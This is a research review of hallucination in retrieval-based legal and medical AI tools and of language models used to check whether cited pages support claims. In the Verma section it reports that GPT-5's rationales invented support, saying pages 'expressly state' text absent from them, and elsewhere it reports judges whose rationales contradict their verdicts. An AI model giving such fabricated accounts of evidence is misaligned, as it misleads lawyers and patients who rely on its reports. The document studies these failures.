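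Better search would have prevented only some of these errors. The tools list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and judge what had probably gone wrong. Poor retrieval contributed to 47 percent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers. For instance, when the researchers asked it about the "moral wrong doctrine", it relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated concept with a similar name. Poor retrieval contributed to only 20 percent of Westlaw's hallucinated answers. Reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent, often when the retrieved documents looked relevant. These diagnoses are uncertain because the tools do not show which passages the model received.

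Westlaw's tool also repeatedly stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the text and dropped any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, readers would have had the most trouble checking the claims most likely to be wrong. A measure that evaluates only cited claims would also miss them.

### What has changed in law since then

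The products in that study are no longer current. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* notes that LexisNexis released a newer assistant, Protégé, in January 2025, and that Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August 2025. Many general chatbots now search the web, so comparing a legal product with a chatbot no longer amounts to comparing retrieval with no retrieval. LLRX summarizes an October 2025 report by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which ChatGPT with web search answered 80 percent of legal research questions accurately, compared with 78 to 81 percent for specialized legal tools and 69 percent for human lawyers.

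Errors still reach the courts. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* describes *U.S. v. Farris*, an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) separately found more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, with the number growing each year. These counts show that the problem persists, but they don't measure how often the tools fail, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. They also combine tools with and without retrieval.

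The best evidence on error rates in newer systems comes from pipelines that researchers build themselves. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) examined eight of these pipelines, which combined two search methods with four models, using 317 questions about the European Union's data protection law (GDPR) and Luxembourg's civil code. One search method, BM25, looks for shared words, while the other, E5, compares numerical representations of meaning. They counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not settle it.

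GPT-5 with BM25 did best overall. On the GDPR, only 1.5 percent of its claims were hallucinated, but its answers averaged almost 18 claims, so 20.1 percent of the answers contained at least one hallucinated claim. At the other extreme, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, hallucinated at least one claim in 48.3 percent of its GDPR answers with E5.

The good result only partly carried over to new questions. A legal expert wrote another 142, and on those about the civil code, 33.8 percent of GPT-5's answers contained a hallucinated claim, up from 8.3 percent on the earlier questions with the same search method. The older GPT-4 with E5 did best on the new questions, with hallucinated claims in 4.2 percent of GDPR answers and 8.5 percent of civil code answers. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held. The gap between the GPT models and Llama did persist, but the best system changed.

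Their figures for contradictions need more caution. They report contradicted claims in 16.6 percent of GPT-5's answers with BM25 on the original civil code questions, twice the share with any hallucinated claim. By their definitions, every contradicted claim is also a hallucinated one, so the first figure should not exceed the second.

Systems had more trouble with false premises here than in the Stanford study, where the tools answered such questions more accurately than any other type. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many systems answered as if it did. GPT-5 with BM25 made no errors on the 13 false-premise questions in the original set. But on the expert's questions, about 31 percent of its false-premise answers on the GDPR and 32 percent of those on the civil code contained a hallucinated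 claim.

Neither study isolates what a model does when the search returns plausible but wrong authority. Demir tested a similar situation without a search. Each of the 5,314 test items was a passage from a court opinion that cited another case, with the description of that case's holding (its legal ruling) removed. The model had to choose the missing holding from five candidates or answer that none applied. In 1,670 items, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from a different case, so the correct answer was "none."

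Six general models chose a wrong holding in 38 to 86 percent of the items that lacked the right one. Jev had the lowest rate, 30 percent. It is one of a newer type of model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. But it also declined to choose in 26 percent of the items that did contain the right holding. The general models were mostly small, cheap versions running with little reasoning, so stronger ones may do better. Still, a model faces much the same task when its retrieval system finds similar cases but misses the controlling one.

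Demir accepted an answer from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash only when a second model chose the same option. This cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent of items, but it also raised the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was present, from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. For a lawyer this is probably a good tradeoff, since a needless check takes a few minutes while a wrong citation can lead to sanctions.

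### Medical answers and the pages they cite

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, the best-known medical test of the sources that models cite. The researchers asked seven models 800 medical questions and requested web sources with each answer. A language model split the answers into statements, and a program downloaded the cited pages. An automatic checker then compared the statements in each answer with the pages that answer cited, about 58,000 statement-source pairs in all.

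A statement counted as supported if at least one of the pages cited in the answer supported it, which is more lenient than citation correctness. An answer counted as fully supported only if every statement in it was supported.

To validate the checker, the researchers had doctors judge a sample of the pairs. The checker agreed with the doctors' consensus about 88 percent of the time.

Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported. Across all seven models, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported. Checker errors could change the 30 percent figure somewhat. If the checker wrongly rejected 12 percent of supported statements and wrongly passed 12 percent of unsupported ones, a reported support rate of 70 percent would correspond to a true rate of about 76 percent, which would still leave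 almost a quarter of statements unsupported.

Unsupported statements also seem to cluster in some answers. If each statement independently had a 70 percent chance of being supported, only about 17 percent of five-statement answers would be fully supported, but more than half of GPT-4o's answers were. A patient therefore can't infer much from the average support rate about whether a particular answer is supported.

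SourceCheckup is good evidence about citations but weaker evidence about how retrieval affects medical content. A model without web access has to recall web addresses from its training, and many of them don't work. The statements that cite them then count as unsupported even if they are accurate. Web search removes most of that problem, so a better score may reflect working links more than more accurate medical content. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of search.

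*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on AI health misinformation, separates three things readers need to know: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation. Citations as usually displayed often show only that the source exists, and not always reliably. A page about adults, for example, may fully support a statement about a dose but still be the wrong source for a child. SourceCheckup tests whether sources exist and support the claims, but not whether they are adequate for the reader's situation.

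*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also notes that retrieval can improve medical answers but does not eliminate false statements, and that existing methods do not trace and correct each claim in a long answer.

### The same model with and without excerpts

A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only the information it may use. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) ran three models under three conditions. In the first, the model could use only the retrieved excerpts and had to decline to answer if they were insufficient. In the second, it received the excerpts but could also draw on its training. In the third, it received no excerpts.

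They used 1,500 medical questions based on clinical guidelines and similar texts, and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia page. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

| Questions | Model | Excerpts only | Excerpts and memory | Memory only |
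|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, complex reasoning | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.176 | 0.357 | 0.340 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | GPT-4o mini | 0.089 | 0.161 | 0.127 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | Llama 3 8B | 0.226 | 0.306 | 0.306 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.473 | 0.579 | 0.515 |
| HotpotQA, hard | GPT-4o mini | 0.411 | 0.609 | 0.427 |
| HotpotQA, hard | Llama 3 8B | 0.149 | 0.296 | 0.195 |

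Giving the models excerpts to use alongside their own memory helped all three on the hard HotpotQA questions. On the complex medical questions, it helped two of them slightly and left Llama's score unchanged. Restricting the models to the excerpts gave the lowest score in every row.

That last result does not show that strict grounding makes a model less trustworthy, because the score gives no credit for declining to answer, even when the excerpts do not contain the answer. The score also rewards a model for correctly recalling a fact from training, even if the excerpts do not support it. Someone who wants the most correct answers might therefore prefer the second condition, but the first might be better for someone who needs to check every claim.

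Excerpts can also lead a model to miss a question it would otherwise answer correctly. One HotpotQA question asks about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier whose title indicated that he had been castrated. Without excerpts, GPT-4o mini correctly answered "Serb". With excerpts and memory it answered "Bosnian", and with excerpts alone it gave no answer.

### Why better retrieval may not bring better support

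To see where things went wrong, Elchafei and colleagues broke the questions into smaller ones called facets. One question asked for the Oklahoma footballer who played in the 1951 Sugar Bowl and later won the Heisman Trophy. They split it into one question about who played in that game and another about whether Billy Vessels won the trophy. For each facet, they recorded how similar the retrieved passages were to the question, then used an entailment model to score how well those passages supported the answer.

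The two measures were only weakly and inconsistently related. Answers often lacked support when the retrieved passages looked highly relevant, and some had support when retrieval was poor. The researchers attribute few of the problems to retrieval. By their count, the search found nothing relevant for 7.0 percent of medical facets and 5.8 percent of HotpotQA facets, while the model overrode relevant evidence in 28.4 and 42.3 percent, respectively. They do not conclude that retrieval is useless, because excerpts corrected a model's error in about 38 percent of facets in both sets.

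The category of overridden evidence probably includes some failed searches. In the Billy Vessels example, the best passage for the first facet had a high similarity score of 0.82. When the researchers restricted the model to the excerpts, it gave no answer. When they let it use its memory, it named Vessels, but this answer had a support score of 0.00 against the passages. They classify the case as overridden evidence. But a passage can be about the right football game without including the names of the players. If the retrieved passages lacked that fact, the model correctly filled a gap from memory rather than overriding evidence.

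The finding is therefore more secure if it is narrowed to the claim that a high similarity score does not show that the excerpts will support the answer. Many systems choose excerpts by similarity, so a developer who tunes the search to raise this score may not get better-supported answers. It is less certain that models often ignore sufficient evidence. Elchafei and colleagues also did not replace their search method with a better one and measure the change, and all three of their models are now old.

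Das and colleagues compared search methods and found that the effect depended on the model and the documents. Replacing BM25 with E5 reduced the share of Mixtral answers with a hallucinated claim from 41.1 to 13.7 percent on the civil code, but raised GPT-5's share from 20.1 to 36.2 percent on the GDPR. They did not separately measure which method found better passages, so the comparison shows that the choice of search method matters, but not that better passages lead to worse answers.

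Mala, Gezici and Giannotti put more weight on retrieval. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, they studied three small open models with several search methods. They hold that unsupported statements arise mainly when the model writes its answer, but that incomplete or misleading excerpts make them more common, and they stress the need for robust retrieval. This is compatible with the weak relationship that Elchafei and colleagues found, because a model cannot draw support from a passage that the search missed, but may also fail to use one that the search found.

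### Invented sources, unsupported claims and reasoning

The evidence is strongest that retrieval reduces invented sources, partly because a program that links only to documents it has retrieved will link to real ones. The rest of the model's text can still refer to sources that do not exist. Westlaw's tool described a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules, and Magesh and colleagues mention a report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 before that year had begun.

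The evidence that retrieval reduces unsupported claims is moderate. The legal products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, and in the question-answering tests, excerpts corrected many of the errors that models made from memory. But the legal products differed from GPT-4 in more than retrieval, and the question-answering tests mainly scored whether answers were correct. None of these studies gives a reliable estimate of how much retrieval alone reduces unsupported claims. Some unsupported claims remained, from about 30 percent of the statements in GPT-4o's medical answers to 1.5 percent of the claims from the best GDPR system, although the two tests count different things.

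Of the possible effects of retrieval, better reasoning has the least support. The higher HotpotQA scores could mean only that the excerpts supplied a missing fact, not that the model reasoned better. None of these comparisons tested reasoning separately, which would require giving a model the same facts with and without retrieval and checking whether its conclusions followed from them.

One randomized trial suggests that better legal reasoning does not always come with better-supported claims. According to LLRX, Schwarcz and colleagues had 127 law students complete legal tasks with different tools. Those who used Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, produced about as many hallucinations as students who worked without AI. Those who used OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview without retrieval produced better analysis but introduced hallucinations. A groundedness score would have favored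 the Vincent AI group, even though the o1-preview group's analysis was better. The two tools differed in more than retrieval, so neither result can be attributed to retrieval alone.

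## Checking whether a cited page supports a legal claim

Someone has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the claim it is cited for. In the 2024 test of commercial legal tools, people did this by hand. A law firm that wanted to check every citation in every brief would need a program to do it.

In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether language models can judge if a cited page supports a legal claim. US legal citations often name a page as well as a case. In "*Mullane*, 339 U.S. 306, 314", for example, the opinion begins on page 306 and the support for the claim should be on page 314. The model received a paragraph from a legal document with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole opinion if the citation named no page. It had to decide whether the cited text supported the claim, which would make the citation "on point", and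 give its reasons. The model did not have to search for the text, so poor retrieval cannot explain its mistakes.

### From the wrong case to the wrong page

The citations came from two public collections, one of court opinions and one of briefs, which are the arguments that lawyers file with a court. Verma kept only citations that offer a case as direct support for a legal claim, treated the originals as valid, and made bad ones in three ways:

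- **Easy:** replace the cited case with one from an unrelated document.
- **Medium:** replace it with another case cited nearby in the same document. Only the opinions allowed this, because the collection of briefs lacks the preceding paragraphs.
- **Hard:** keep the case and change only the page number.

Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google judged the results. One, GPT-5.4, ran with and without extended reasoning (working through a problem at length before answering), making fourteen configurations. The fourteen configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the easy corruptions and 74 to 93 percent of the medium ones. On the hard ones they caught only 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. The table shows six of the fourteen. A false alarm is a valid citation that the checker rejected.

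| Checker | Opinions: wrong pages caught (%) | Opinions: false alarms (%) | Briefs: wrong pages caught (%) | Briefs: false alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 34.9 | 79.6 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 11.6 | 77.0 | 14.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.5 | 15.6 | 64.0 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8 | 13.1 | 82.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5 | 4.1 | 54.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3 | 11.0 | 82.7 | 11.9 |

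GPT-4o caught the most wrong pages in opinions, but it also rejected more than a third of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected very few valid citations but missed almost two-thirds of the wrong pages. Extended reasoning improved GPT-5.4 on both measures. Its catch rate for wrong pages rose by 11 percentage points in opinions and 18 in briefs, and it rejected slightly fewer valid citations. It still missed 40 percent of the wrong pages in opinions and 18 percent in briefs.

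Stronger models are now available and may do better, but greater general ability did not reliably help in this test. Opus 4.6 caught fewer wrong pages than two less capable Claude models. Small differences between models on the briefs may be due to chance, since at most 145 of the citations in them named a page.

Checkers did better on briefs. Verma suggests this is because lawyers may state narrower claims than judges do, which would make a wrong page easier to notice, but did not measure this.

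Changing the page number does not guarantee a bad citation, because an opinion may make the same point on two pages. To check the intended answers, three legal analysts each judged 23 citations from each collection without seeing those answers. Their judgments matched the answers 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs. The sample is small, and the analysts could read the full opinion, while the checkers had only the page. According to the paper's appendix, most of the brief citations that all three analysts judged were medium corruptions, a type that the brief test did not contain. It is therefore unclear how well their judgments validate the wrong-page citations in briefs.

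Labeling errors probably do not explain the main result. Even if 12 percent of the altered pages in opinions did support the claim, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning correctly accepted every one of them, it would have caught only about 68 percent of the truly bad citations.

### The casino page

One of the hard examples concerns the "bespeaks caution" doctrine in securities law, under which courts read a company's optimistic statements together with the warnings that accompany them. The passage quoted a court's remark that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cited page 364 of a decision about Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. Verma changed the page to 371, which is about the intense competition among casinos in Atlantic City and does not contain the quoted remark.

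GPT-5 accepted the citation. Its rationale was that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider an alleged misrepresentation "within the context in which it was communicated". Page 371 contains no such sentence. The page is on topic, since it describes the kind of warning the doctrine is about, but it does not state the doctrine.

In about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 missed, its rationale claimed that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that is not there. GPT-5 was supposed to catch unsupported claims, but it invented support for these. In one example, the altered citation pointed to a dissent, an opinion by judges who disagreed with the court's decision. GPT-5 wrote that the passage "emphasizes" a rule about reading contracts against the party that drafted them, but the dissent does not state that rule. A lawyer who read only the rationale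 would have no reason to doubt it.

### Shared topic or memory

Verma attributes the checkers' errors to their treating a shared topic as support. The results fit this explanation well, since the catch rate falls as the substituted text gets closer to the original in topic. One failure on an easy corruption also suggests this. A citation to *Wesberry v. Sanders*, on the power of courts to review congressional districts, was randomly replaced with one to *Bartlett v. Strickland*, another case about voting districts. The checker accepted the replacement, although *Bartlett* addresses a different legal question and does not contain the words that the passage quotes.

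Recall from training data is another possible cause, which the study did not test. In a hard example from *SEC v. Chenery*, GPT-5 wrote that the page contained the "exact language" that an agency need not justify its decisions "in any particular manner or with artistic refinement". The passage had originally cited page 462 for this point, but the checker was given page 457. GPT-5 could have recalled the words if this well-known opinion was in its training data, or it could have taken some of them from the passage it was checking.

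*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) provides some evidence that judges do not rely only on the text they are given. In one condition, a judge received passages written for other claims instead of the relevant evidence. It should nearly always have declined to decide, but it reached a verdict on 43 of 300 claims. In 33 of those cases, the verdict matched the one it gave with the right evidence. This would be expected if the judge was already inclined toward a verdict before reading the passages, although some of the passages may have been relevant by chance.

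How worrying the wrong-page result is depends on its cause. In these examples, the case supports the claim, but on a different page from the one cited. A checker that has memorized the case may therefore correctly judge that the case supports the claim but wrongly accept the cited page. It might do better when no page of the case supports the claim, because there would be no supporting text to recall.

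A separate benchmark by Liu and colleagues is consistent with this. They inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs, added model-written false statements of case holdings, and gave AI agents tools to search for the cited opinions. GPT-5 caught every invented case, 95.2 percent of altered quotations and 83.2 percent of claims that misrepresented a case, but 52.8 percent of wrong page numbers. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, caught 66.4 percent of the misrepresentations and 3.6 percent of the wrong page numbers.

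Part of that gap comes from missing text and page numbers rather than from judgment. Free case databases often lack page numbers, and about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Verma's checkers had the page and still missed many of the errors. The 83.2 percent also came with many false alarms, since only 40.8 percent of what GPT-5 flagged was a real error.

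Real briefs do contain wrong page numbers. When Liu and colleagues reviewed GPT-5's apparent false alarms, they found genuine mistakes in briefs filed before 2022, including a citation to page 67 of a Supreme Court decision that should have been to page 68. A mistake like that delays the reader by a minute, whereas citing a case that doesn't support the claim on any page can undermine the argument. Changing page numbers is a good way to test whether a checker reads the page, but it does not measure how often checkers would miss the more serious error.

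### Stricter instructions and text search

Verma next tried a stricter prompt, instructing the checker to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, to judge that page rather than the whole case, and not to accept a shared topic as support. The prompt also prohibited writing "expressly states" unless the words, or a close paraphrase, were on the page.

Every model then caught more of the wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but false alarms also rose by 1 to 25 points. Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more skeptical overall, not more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, which caught 19 points more of the wrong pages in opinions but also rejected 25 points more of the valid citations. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, because that model caught 15 points more of the wrong pages in opinions and 23 points more in briefs, while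 its false alarms rose by less than 2 points in each.

Gains on new citations may be smaller because the prompt came from a study of GPT-5's errors on the same test, and its example of a bad citation is one of the test items.

A simple text search, with no language model, would have caught some of the errors. Many of the hard examples quote the cited case word for word. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page in one of these examples, the quotation was missing from that page 92 percent of the time. In the other 8 percent, the quotation was on the altered page, and some of those citations may be valid.

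However, the search has to tolerate small differences. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, a judge quoted the part of an answer that broke a rule. An exact search found only 62 percent of the 1,343 quotations. Most of the others differed only in formatting, or the judge had shortened or reordered them. Only 85 were absent from the answers, so an exact-match rule would have rejected about six times as many quotations as it should have.

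Text search cannot help when the claim is a paraphrase. One option is to ask separately whether the cited page covers the claim's topic and whether it supports the claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) did this with 624 pairs of claims and web citations. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook. The citation passes on topic because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it fails on support because the textbook defines them as infinite sums.

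The researchers planted many sources that were on topic but did not support the claim they were cited for. By their final labels, 79.3 percent of the sources were on topic and only 18.4 percent supported the claim, so at least 60.9 percent were on topic but did not support it.

The eight judges had F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.75 on support, where 1 would be perfect. A judge that counted every on-topic source as support would have done much worse, with fewer than one in four of its "supported" verdicts correct. The eight judges still did not fully separate relevance from support. Leung and colleagues found that the judges disagreed about relevance most often when a source was on topic but contradicted the claim. The study did not compare asking about relevance and support separately with asking a single question, so it does not show how much the separation helps.

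A checker can take a similar shortcut when a claim has several conditions, by testing one prominent condition and then accepting the whole claim. The scoring guide in *When Verification Fails* (2026) gives this shortcut the lowest marks, and gives the highest to a checker that lists every condition before testing any.

### Checkers that demand too much

A checker can also be too strict. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to judge 293 claims from three fact-checking collections. Unlike the legal checkers, the model could answer "not enough information". They traced whether the evidence that human annotators had relied on reached the model.

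For 33 claims, the system's final answer was "not enough information", even though the judge had all of that evidence and the annotators had reached a definite verdict. Automatic rules had overturned the judge's verdict in 18 of these cases, and the judge had reached no verdict in the other 15.

In several of the 15 cases, the annotators and the judge differed on how much inference to allow. One claim called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, but the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators counted this as a refutation. The judge did not, which is reasonable because a film can be both. In four other cases, the evidence traced a story to a satirical or fabricated news site. The annotators counted this as a refutation, but the judge did not, because the passages did not address the event itself. Another four cases required a further step, such as dividing two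 figures to check a percentage.

This reading of the cases is tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no person independently validated them. The 18-to-15 split comes directly from the saved outputs.

The same system could also be too lenient. The annotators had found too little evidence for a verdict on 65 Wikipedia claims. When the system could search only a few dozen selected passages, mostly unrelated to these claims, it correctly answered "not enough information" for 49 of them. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the right subjects and answered correctly for only 14. Nearly all the errors were definite verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether those verdicts had real support, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong. But one would expect such a drop if pages on the right subject make a judge give verdicts too readily.

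How much inference a checker should allow depends partly on its instructions. Verma's basic prompt was ambiguous on this point because it included both a question about whether the page supported the claim "explicitly or implicitly" and advice that indirect references generally do not count.

The fact-checking study also found rationales that contradicted the verdict. One claim stated that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. In its rationale, the judge correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but it entered "supported" as its verdict. When ten models judged identical evidence, eight contradicted themselves this way. On the casino page, GPT-5's rationale agreed with its verdict but misdescribed the evidence. A reader therefore cannot use either the rationale or the verdict to confirm the other.

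### What a "supported" verdict is worth

The value of a verdict depends on which errors are likely. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations in a set of court opinions are bad, a figure chosen only for illustration. At the rates in Verma's test, GPT-5.4 with reasoning would accept about 826 of the 950 valid citations under the basic prompt and 765 under the stricter one. The number of bad citations it accepts depends on what is wrong with them:

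| What is wrong with the 50 bad citations | Bad citations accepted | Bad share of all accepted citations |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated case | about 0 | under 0.1% |
| Another case cited nearby | 5 | 0.6% |
| Right case, wrong page | 20 | 2.4% |
| Right case, wrong page, stricter prompt | 13 | 1.7% |

Before the check, 5 percent of the citations were bad. After a "supported" verdict, a citation is very unlikely to be to an unrelated case, but the chance that it gives the wrong page falls only by half. The stricter prompt would catch about seven more wrong pages but also reject about 61 more valid citations. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long each rejected citation takes to check by hand.

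A correct verdict that a page supports a claim does not establish that the case is still good law. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether LLM judges could tell if a cited document was still in force. The judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations when they were also given a publisher's record that omitted the replacement than when they had only the texts. This happened even when the record contained only the true statement that it listed no replacement.

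When checking retrieval-grounded explanations, a checker normally receives something more like the nearby case or the wrong page than the unrelated case. A search picks excerpts because they resemble the question, so nearly all of them share a topic with the claim. For example, the advice to stop drug A shares a topic with the two excerpts about bleeding, and a checker could mistake that for support. If it also wrote that the excerpts "expressly state" the advice, a reader could catch the error only by looking for the sentence in the excerpts.

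## A groundedness check that did not predict correct answers

Suppose a checker is right and the cited page does support the answer. It is tempting to conclude that the answer is more likely to be correct, and to block answers that fail the check. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a formula that shows when this works:

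P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

A groundedness check helps predict whether a claim is true only if true and false claims pass it at different rates. *PageRecall* (Chauhan, 2026) measured both rates and found little difference.

### The audit

Chauhan built a system for *LitTraceQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about machine-learning papers. For each question, a system must find the relevant papers in a pool of 27,487, cite the page and any table or figure that holds the evidence, and give an answer. The benchmark scores the evidence and the answer separately.

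The first version of the system gave its model, Claude Sonnet 5, four pages from each paper, chosen by keyword search. On average these included only 52.6 percent of the pages that annotators had marked as evidence. When the four pages included a marked page, 45 of the model's 48 citations were to the right page. In the 45 cases where they included none, the model cited nothing 14 times, a wrong page 24 times and, with the help of a list of captions, the right page 7 times. Chauhan then gave the model whole papers.

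The model could still cite a page that did not support its answer, so Chauhan added an audit. A separate call to the same model receives the question, the answer and the text of the cited pages, and must reject any claim the pages do not state, even a true one. The audit is closer to a test of citation correctness than of groundedness, because the answering model was given the whole paper, not only the cited pages.

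The auditor found support for 39 of 67 answer components:

| Answer type | Auditor's verdict | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Supported | 22 | 3 | 88% |
| Multiple choice | Unsupported | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| Free-form | Supported | 8 | 6 | 57% |
| Free-form | Unsupported | 5 | 7 | 42% |

Chauhan had expected the groundedness verdict to predict correctness, and in an earlier version of the system it seemed to. In the final version, unsupported multiple-choice answers were correct slightly more often than supported ones. Chauhan concludes that support is nearly independent of correctness on this data.

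### How much 67 answers can show

The main weakness is the small sample, which leaves the data compatible with either no link or a large one between support and correctness. For multiple choice, supported answers were correct 6 percentage points less often than unsupported ones, with a 95 percent interval from 24 points less often to 18 points more often (by Newcombe's method, which suits small samples). For free-form answers, supported answers were correct 15 points more often, with an interval from 21 points less often to 46 points more often.

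The multiple-choice test had very little chance of finding a link because the system made only four errors. If support were unrelated to correctness, one or two of those errors would be expected among the unsupported answers, and one was. Even if three had been unsupported, a result at least that strong would occur by chance about 16 percent of the time. The result would have passed the usual 5 percent threshold only if all four had been unsupported. A few changed answers can also substantially alter the counts. When Chauhan re-asked the questions with the options in different orders and took a majority vote, two answers changed, both from wrong to right.

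Using the same model as answerer and auditor also weakens the finding. The auditor rejected 28 of the 67 components, so it did not automatically approve its own work. But Chauhan reports no comparison with human verdicts, and a model that misinterprets a passage when answering may repeat the error when auditing. That would label wrong answers "supported" and hide a real link between support and correctness. Even audit errors unrelated to correctness would shrink the measured gap. If 60 percent of answers truly had support and the auditor erred 16 percent of the time in each direction, a true accuracy gap of 30 points would appear as about 20.

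Blind guessing among four options would get about 4 of the 16 unsupported answers right, and the model got 15, so guessing is a lesser concern. Listed options can still help a model recognize or work out an answer without the cited page. Free-form questions remove that help, and their results lean in the expected direction. But some of the 13 free-form answers marked wrong may be right, because the benchmark requires an exact match and the system's answers are terse while the reference answers are full sentences.

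Support on an uncited page would not weaken the finding, but it would change what the finding means. The system reads cited tables and figures from page images, while the auditor gets only the extracted text, which often lacks equations. Some of the 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers may therefore rest on the paper but cite the wrong page, or rest on part of the cited page that is missing from the extracted text. Others may come from the model's memory, as Chauhan suspects. An "unsupported" verdict on a free-form or multiple-choice answer does not distinguish between these cases.

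### What blocking unsupported answers costs

The benchmark gives a blank answer the same score as a wrong one, so blocking answers cannot raise accuracy, however well the filter identifies wrong ones. Blocking the 16 unsupported multiple-choice answers would remove 15 correct answers and one wrong one, lowering accuracy from 37/41 (0.902) to 22/41 (0.537). Chauhan therefore uses the audit to report problems but not to block answers.

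A score that penalizes errors gives a fairer test. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) uses one that awards 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Under it, blocking would still lower the multiple-choice total, from 33 points to 19, but would raise the free-form total from 0 to 2. For blocking to be worthwhile in multiple choice, a wrong answer would have to do more than 15 times as much harm as a correct one does good. For free-form answers, it would only have to do more than five-sevenths as much. These ratios rest on very few answers, but they show that whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the kind of question and the harm an error does.

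Other small tests found that strict checks block good answers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) looked at questions that the supplied text only partly covers. Ragas scored all 20 hand-labeled answers below 1, including five that the author judged free of unsupported claims, and no threshold separated those five from the rest. It counted arithmetic on supplied figures, and even the statement "I don't have that information", as unsupported.

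In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a campus tutor withheld three of twelve answers because they failed quotation and citation checks. Two of those answers lacked sufficient evidence, but the third was to an answerable question. One answer that passed the checks presented a conditional financial benefit as guaranteed.

An alternative is to train the answering model to decline when the search fails. *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) trained a model on versions of the same question with supporting evidence, conflicting evidence and no evidence. Across four datasets, the model learned to decline when the search had missed the answer, with no statistically detectable loss of accuracy on questions that had supporting evidence. Judging whether partly relevant evidence is enough remains unsolved.

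### The right cause and the wrong evidence

*TriFleetRCA* (Patel, Mohanty and Chaudhary, 2026), a fault-diagnosis study, shows how a correct answer can come with a bad citation. The researchers introduced four kinds of fault into a live cluster run by Kubernetes, software that manages applications across several machines. They then asked a 14-billion-parameter open model for the cause and the lines of evidence that showed it. They counted an answer as grounded if at least one cited line contained the sign of the fault.

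For three of the faults, all 75 analyses passed. For the fourth, a network policy that blocked all outgoing traffic, none of the 25 did. The model correctly wrote "DNS resolution failure due to blocked egress", but it cited symptoms (an application error, a scheduling event and the state of a container). An engineer who followed those citations would inspect the application instead of the policy that was breaking it.

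The abstract states that the model diagnosed one fault correctly and cited it incorrectly in every trial. The detailed results are less uniform. In the three main configurations, which differed in how widely the system searched for evidence, the model named the blocked traffic as the cause in 10 of 15 analyses. Across all four faults, those configurations give this table:

| Cited evidence | Right cause | Wrong cause |
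|---|---|---|
| Contains the sign of the fault | 44 | 1 |
| Does not contain it | 10 | 5 |

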